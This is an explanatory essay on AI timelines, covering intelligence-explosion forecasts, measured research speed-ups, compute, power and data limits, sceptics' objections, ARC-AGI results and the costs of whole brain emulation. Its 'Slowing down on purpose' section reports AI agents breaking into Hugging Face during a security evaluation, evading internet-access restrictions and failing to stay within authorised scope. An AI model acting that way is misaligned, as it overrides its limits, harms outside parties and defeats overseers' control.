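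Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate growth in capability and earlier studies to estimate growth in efficiency. Each estimate has a threshold of 1, like λ/β. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, and 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. This happened in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The speed of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had underestimated, is again the most important unknown. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high if experiments are a bottleneck.

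### From the feedback loop to a date

Tom Davidson included this feedback loop in a 2023 forecast for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find this profitable and could do it within a year. His best guess was that training the second system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

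He then simulated how quickly developers would cover that distance through better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets. In his full model, they took about 12 years if people did all the research. They took about five if AI took over research tasks as it became able to do them and also raised the economic output that pays for training. After he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than ten months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12 years.

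Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and he thought AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold. This step is the most vulnerable to a shortage of experiments, because a tenfold increase in labour may produce much less than a tenfold increase in research.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, made the idea famous. In it, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. A superhuman coder is a system that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. Two supplements explained the dates. The timelines supplement forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, and one of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time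 horizons until they were long enough for that work.

The takeoff supplement estimated how long people alone would need for each later step, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. It assumed that progress would be five times as fast with a superhuman coder and 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher. A step that would take people alone four years would then take between two and ten months.

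In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, much of it about a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 29 months, and the next ten take only about ten months more. The model therefore gives almost the same date whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month or of several lifetimes. Titotal argued that the past data gave little support to this curve and that many other curves fitted them at least as well.

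Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he and his colleagues still thought that each doubling should take less time than the last. They argue that people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI system that matches them at every length of task has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has already started or that 10 per cent is the right figure.

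The AI 2027 forecasters were never as confident as their title suggested. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay by members of both camps, gives the forecasters' median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, while Lifland and his co-author Thomas Larsen both said 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. Both camps agreed that partial automation would speed up research only moderately, because the remaining human work would hold it back. The AI 2027 team expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI did all the research, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expected a shortage of real-world data and feedback to keep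 limiting it.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's group replaced the old supplements with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the automation of coding separately from the automation of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, and it treats compute for experiments as a separate input. Its dates for automating coding were later than the old model's, mainly because the group assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier, with medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an automated coder. These dates aren't comparable with those for strong AGI, which is a much harder target.

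The group also compared its scenario with events. It first judged that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent. In the scenario, the superhuman coder appears 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would take about 31 months, until the autumn of 2027. But these grades cover the part of the scenario in which people still do most of the research. The scenario described that part fairly well, which is only weak evidence about the intelligence explosion that follows.

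### How much does AI speed up research today?

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. The tools have since improved a great deal, but the result is a good reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own productivity.

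In a follow-up with newer tools, developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. By then, many developers were keeping some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving may have been larger.

Most later figures come from surveys or from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about four times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, and that lines of code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos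 Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The test of decisions is the most informative of these because it concerns judgement, which people usually expect machines to acquire last. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a programmer can write eight times as many without discovering anything. A hundredfold increase in the share of research compute could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

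Large gains on individual tasks can also produce only a modest gain in overall progress. If AI makes 60 per cent of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole takes 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of the original time, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has said that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast, which is consistent with that, but its figure also includes the effect of extra chips and staff. Naam objects that OpenAI's agents have hardly become more dependable on real research tasks, and this may be one reason overall progress speeds up less than individual tasks do. Researchers have to check the work of an assistant that often fails, and a faster assistant doesn't make their checking faster.

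Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate how much uplift the loop would need to sustain itself. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. If the ratio λ/β is 1, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15 per cent for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model in early 2025, when the uplift was close to zero. To meet the threshold, the newer model would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. A fourfold gain is only about 9 per cent a point, and METR's survey figures give only 2 to 4 per cent.

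Their conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough depends heavily on assuming that efficiency triples each year. They also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If effort still triples, the ratio rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which Anthropic's fourfold figure would exceed. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold, which would lower the ratio and raise the threshold. Two of the nine economists, in a note for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point may also have risen above the 9 per cent average, since the latest models seem to help researchers far more per point than earlier ones did.

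Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs. Training then takes about half as much compute, but further work on that process saves almost nothing. Progress would surge and then slow down until AI could improve the other process too, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so models could get much better at optimising software without improving as much at skills that are harder to test.

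Forecasters differ on how soon AI will substantially speed up its own development. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a system could build its successor without help and still take as long as people do.

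## What could slow or stop progress?

Clark's forecast assumes that AI companies can get more chips and will want to keep using them. But money, electricity or data could run short before AI reaches human level, and today's methods could lack something essential. Companies or governments could also decide to slow development.

### How far the money goes

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips deliver about 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year, so the cost of the largest training run grows about 3.8-fold a year (5/1.3).

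Spending can't grow 3.8-fold a year for long. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on its largest training run this year and can never spend more than $100 billion on one. Its budget can grow fiftyfold, which would take just under three years (ln 50/ln 3.8). Raising the limit to $200 billion would add only another six months. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes at close to $40 billion a year.

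Once the budget stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, so progress slows but doesn't stop. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of fifteenfold, and a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of 10. Efficiency might not keep tripling, though, because researchers would have less new compute for experiments.

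The leading companies can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, a 20 per cent share would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

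To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically by then.

Investment is still growing for now. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 to $740 billion over the year. With chips providing 30 per cent more compute per dollar, 84 per cent more money buys about 2.4 times as much compute. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a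 year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a Bank of America survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

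Customers seem keener on AI than investors. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If spending is cut in the next year or so, the cause is therefore more likely to be nervous investors than a lack of customers.

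Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. If investors wait to see the returns from one project before they pay for the next, each wait will be longer, and the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030. The estimate started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI. Epoch AI now finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, so investors evidently aren't waiting yet.

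### Chips, power and data

Money is no use if there is nothing to buy. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
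| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training speed is limited because each step needs the result of the one before, so adding chips eventually stops making training faster. The main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.

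Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power would be the first limit developers reached. That run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and 400 times as much as the largest known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029.

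The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

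The largest known AI data centre draws about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that the highest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster, but developers can spread a training run over several sites. There is no sign yet in this trend that a lack of power has stopped the expansion.

Developers will probably soon stop making training runs longer. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, because a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms. Developers will reach that length in about 2027. After that, the computing power of the chips used for a run will have to grow fivefold a year, instead of 3.6-fold, to keep the total computation per run growing at the same rate. Developers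 also need those chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the words and parts of words that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

Data may run short sooner than the table implies. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP therefore needs about 115 trillion tokens under an older rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only a small part of the network for each token, may do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. The same run would then need 400 trillion tokens, but Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains about 240 trillion tokens.

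Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, which would stretch the archive to the equivalent of 1,200 trillion tokens. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, so three times as much data supports a training run with nine times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in only about 16 months. Video, images and AI-written text could extend the supply, but nobody knows how well they would replace good human writing.

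### What longer reasoning costs

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on two newer ways of using compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which makes each use more expensive.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, to compare the gains from more reasoning and more reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the gain. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning keeps adding the same number of points, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about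 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up because companies had started with so little. If it costs 1 per cent as much as the original training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord estimates that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could afford. In November 2025, he expected one or two more cheap improvements, after which developers would have to rely mainly on longer reasoning.

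Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. By December, a newer one needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of what it had been. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. The reply also notes that Ord had only a few charts to work from, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods can make reinforcement learning more efficient.

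The first system to do something is usually expensive, so falling prices affect when people can afford an ability more than when AI first acquires it. This leaves much of Ord's argument about the frontier intact. The thin evidence is a bigger problem for his argument. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has kept rising steadily since he wrote, though outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning the newer models needed. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so his argument has yet to be tested.

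### Is something essential missing?

Some researchers think that language models would fall short of human intelligence even with unlimited compute. In September 2026, the French publication Alliancy quoted LeCun calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He argues that text contains too little of what people learn by seeing and acting. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. That is fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But people born blind learn to reason well, so intelligence can't depend on the volume of visual data.

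LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, this probability is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 10,000 after 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but current models often notice and correct their errors, which helps them complete software tasks that take people many hours.

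In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training examples and should be combined with explicit rules and symbols. ChatGPT came out eight months later and made the title look wrong, but his complaint about reliability has held up better, since OpenAI's agents have hardly become more dependable on short research tasks. This unreliability is a good reason to expect a delay between impressive demonstrations and AI that can work unsupervised, but it doesn't show that developers can't solve the problem.

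Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning. A new employee gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses what it works out on the job unless somebody saves it in notes. Longer memories and better notes may make up for this in many jobs. Karpathy's objection is easy to test by checking whether a system does a job better in its sixth month than in its first without its developer retraining it.

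Many researchers share these doubts. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But, as with the Cybernews poll, people who doubt current methods may still expect AGI soon. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. Companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which some respondents might have considered scaling and others a new idea.

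### A test built to resist memorisation

A common objection is that language models mostly recombine what they have memorised and will fail at anything new. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, and the test set is kept from developers.

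ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released version 2 in March 2025. The foundation removed puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of rules, and added puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. OpenAI's o3, then one of the best reasoning models, scored about 3 per cent. By 2026 the best systems scored above 90 per cent.

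Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the highest score by a leading model at launch was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI.

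The sceptics are right that a high score doesn't establish AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games are small, closed worlds where a player can try something and see the result at once. Developers can also train models on similar games, so a new game may be more familiar than it looks. But anyone who took the low scores as evidence that language models couldn't cope with novelty should count the high scores as evidence against that claim. The sceptics' prediction has failed twice, the second time after only six months.

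### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, AI companies interrupted their own work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

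Short pauses hardly affect a timeline. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause sets progress back by about an eighth of a doubling, and a company may make up some of that by continuing other research during the pause. Shelving a release delays an AI system's use, but the system already exists. A pause with no end date could matter much more, especially if it also stops the company from using its best models for research, but competitors could still continue their work.

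That is why Dario Amodei called for coordination in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

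Governments have not imposed a slowdown. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord that he and six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tighter regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons current trends might break. Most models of AI progress nevertheless assume no such break. Modellers can measure how fast compute has grown, but they have no comparable record for estimating the chance of an international agreement to slow AI. Some also want to show governments what would happen if they did nothing, and a forecast that assumed a slowdown would be less useful for that.

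If a forecast assumes that nobody slows down, readers have to account for the chance of a slowdown themselves. Suppose a model gives AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2030 without a slowdown. If a reader thinks a serious slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and would cut the chance of AGI by 2030 to 10 per cent, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 per cent. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking directly how a forecast would change under different policies. The answers would also make forecasts easier to judge later, because if governments acted on a warning, AGI could arrive later than predicted even if the model was right.

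## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

A pause in training large AI models would do little to delay whole brain emulation, which depends mainly on microscopes, preserved tissue and knowledge of how neurons work. Emulation also has a different aim from AI development, where the goal is a system that does useful work, whether or not it works like a brain. A useful system that doesn't work like a brain would still fail as an emulation.

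### A diary and a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. An emulation has to reproduce a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to produce the same outputs.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain. A diary of a million words takes up about 6 megabytes. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses, so storing the strength of each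 in one byte would take 164 terabytes, or 27 million times as much.

A "minimal brain emulation" must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and distinguish different types of cell. It must also represent each neuron as at least a simple unit that fires, at a time resolution fine enough to show single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The original report set the threshold for "nearly all" at 90 per cent of neurons, and the group's later summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set it at 95 per cent.

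Learning isn't on the summary's list, so a model could qualify without being able to form new memories. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the project's leader, Maximilian Schons, sets a stricter standard that includes hormones, some cells other than neurons, and changes in the brain's wiring.

An emulation can't match its original spike for spike for long, because even a real brain never responds in exactly the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting differences no larger than this natural variation.

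### Could it work in principle?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the mind depends on the brain's physical workings and that a computer can calculate those workings. They also assume scale separation, meaning that a model accurate down to some level of detail will get the brain's larger-scale behaviour right without representing anything smaller. Engineers rely on scale separation when they calculate how water flows through a pipe without following every molecule.

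Nobody knows where that level lies in the brain, or whether it exists. The roadmap's candidates range from whole brain regions down to single molecules and beyond. Modelling the brain at finer levels requires less understanding of what each part does but more data, and a model built from molecules would need an impossible amount. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include at least the electrical and chemical activity of synapses.

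People who believe in an immaterial soul reject the first assumption. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the second, arguing that human understanding involves physical processes that no computer can calculate. Critics usually reply that the quantum states he proposes wouldn't last long enough in warm, wet tissue to affect a neuron's firing.

Scale separation seems the most likely of the three to fail. Engineers keep software independent of the hardware it runs on, but brains faced no evolutionary pressure toward a similar separation. However, the brain keeps working while constantly replacing its molecules, so it can't depend on the exact state of each one. It could still depend on many small details, such as which receptors a synapse contains.

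Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, points out that attempts at emulation could help philosophers, because emulation can succeed only if these assumptions are true. A working emulation would support all three, at least as far as behaviour is concerned. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a poor scan could also cause it.

Another objection is that a brain can't work properly without its body. Hormones alter mood, and people learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight. But people who lose a limb, or hear through an implant, keep their memories and personality, so a roughly accurate virtual body may be enough. That argument is weaker for hormones, which act on the brain all the time.

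### Would an emulation be conscious?

Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, is interested in medical uses such as replacing damaged parts of the brain. An emulation used this way would have to preserve a patient's sense of self as well as their abilities. The foundation accepts that any test of this depends on philosophical assumptions about the mind.

The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough to produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure of cause and effect, also doubt that an emulation would be conscious, because they think an ordinary computer has the wrong structure, whatever program it runs.

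The usual reply to Searle is that thinking resembles arithmetic more than rain, and a simulated calculation gives a real answer. David Chalmers, another philosopher, imagines a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person talks and behaves as before. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would sincerely describe vivid experiences while having almost none. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the brain made of chips would be conscious too.

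Chalmers's argument shows how strange the alternative is, but doesn't rule it out. It also applies less well to an emulation in a data centre, where the chips aren't connected to one another as the neurons were, unlike the chips in his thought experiment. A supporter of integrated information theory could therefore accept his conclusion and still deny that the emulation is conscious.

Behaviour can't settle whether an emulation is conscious, because both sides expect a faithful one to claim that it is. Anyone thinking of having their brain scanned has good reason to care about the answer, but a forecaster can leave the question open, since the definition of emulation concerns only the brain's causal workings.

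### Recording living neurons

To build an emulation, researchers have to record activity in living brains, map the wiring of preserved ones and fit a model to both sets of data.

Researchers record single neurons mainly with electrodes or light. A fine probe in the brain detects spikes to within a millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand nearby neurons. For calcium imaging, they genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them through a microscope. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex. These recordings are usually too slow to catch individual spikes, and light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

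In people, researchers can record single neurons only during surgery or through implants. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study of eight surgical patients in which probes detected 596 neurons in total, and at most about 100 at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. The number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and faster since optical methods arrived. At the five-year rate, going from a million neurons to the human brain's 86 billion would take about 80 years, but light scattering would probably stop the trend before then.

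Even a complete recording wouldn't show what causes what. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to make A fire and watch B. They can do this in animals with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on and off, but they can't yet do it in a living human brain.

### Mapping dead tissue

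To map the wiring, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into extremely thin sections, which destroys it. They photograph each section with an electron microscope, and software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them.

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. The images therefore need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre is 100,000 of these voxels long on each side, so it contains 100,000³, or 10¹⁵. The best electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and image up to about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for interruptions.

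| Tissue | Voxels | Data at one byte per voxel | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm³ | 10¹⁵ | 1 petabyte | 58 days |
| Mouse brain (500 mm³) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 exabytes | 79 years |
| Human brain (1.2 million mm³) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 zettabytes | 190,000 years |

Twenty microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years, but imaging a human brain in a decade would take 19,000. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The data from one human brain would fill about 7 per cent of the world's digital storage, though compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the data to about 9 exabytes, which the largest data centres could store.

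Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper. A light microscope can't normally separate features less than about 250 nanometres apart, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water. If the tissue expands to 16 times its original length in every direction, features that were about 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins to see which receptors a synapse has, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

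In one demonstration, an ordinary laboratory microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. This is about a tenth as fast as a 91-beam electron microscope, but faster optics should help. Expanding tissue sixteenfold in each dimension multiplies its volume by 4,096, so a whole human brain would swell to nearly 5,000 litres and technicians would have to process it in small pieces.

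### One cent per neuron

Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins parts of different neurons. Even rare mistakes matter because axons are long. At 20 nanometres per image, a one-millimetre axon runs through 50,000 images. Software that makes one mistake per 10,000 images has less than a 1 per cent chance of tracing the whole axon correctly. People therefore have to proofread the results, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron.

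Schons puts the cost of proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 a neuron, which comes to $70 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. That may be too high, since such figures usually come from large cortical neurons, which are among the hardest to trace. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse. At $1,000 a neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion, most of a year's world economic output. For a complete human connectome to cost $1 billion, all the work on each neuron, including imaging, would have to cost about one cent.

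Google's PATHFINDER software checks whether a proposed join would produce something shaped like a real neuron. In tests on high-quality images, it made proofreading about 80 times as fast. If costs fell by the same factor, $1,000 would become $12.50, and proofreading would cost under $1 billion for a mouse brain but still more than $1 trillion for a human brain.

Protein barcodes could avoid much of the tracing. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own random combination drawn from a set of 18 proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, which allows 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing.

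Twenty-five proteins would give about 34 million combinations, or barcodes, so roughly 2,600 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Most of those neurons would be far enough apart to distinguish by position. It is harder to get the barcodes into the cells, because one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of them. Neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

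Even free proofreading wouldn't bring the cost of a human connectome down to a cent per neuron. Schons estimates that if software did nearly all the proofreading, the first connectome would still cost about $100 billion, or more than a dollar per neuron. Later ones would cost tens of billions because the microscopes would already exist.

### Turning neurons into equations

The simplest models treat each neuron as a point with a single voltage. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming current raises the voltage while some of the charge leaks away:

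τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

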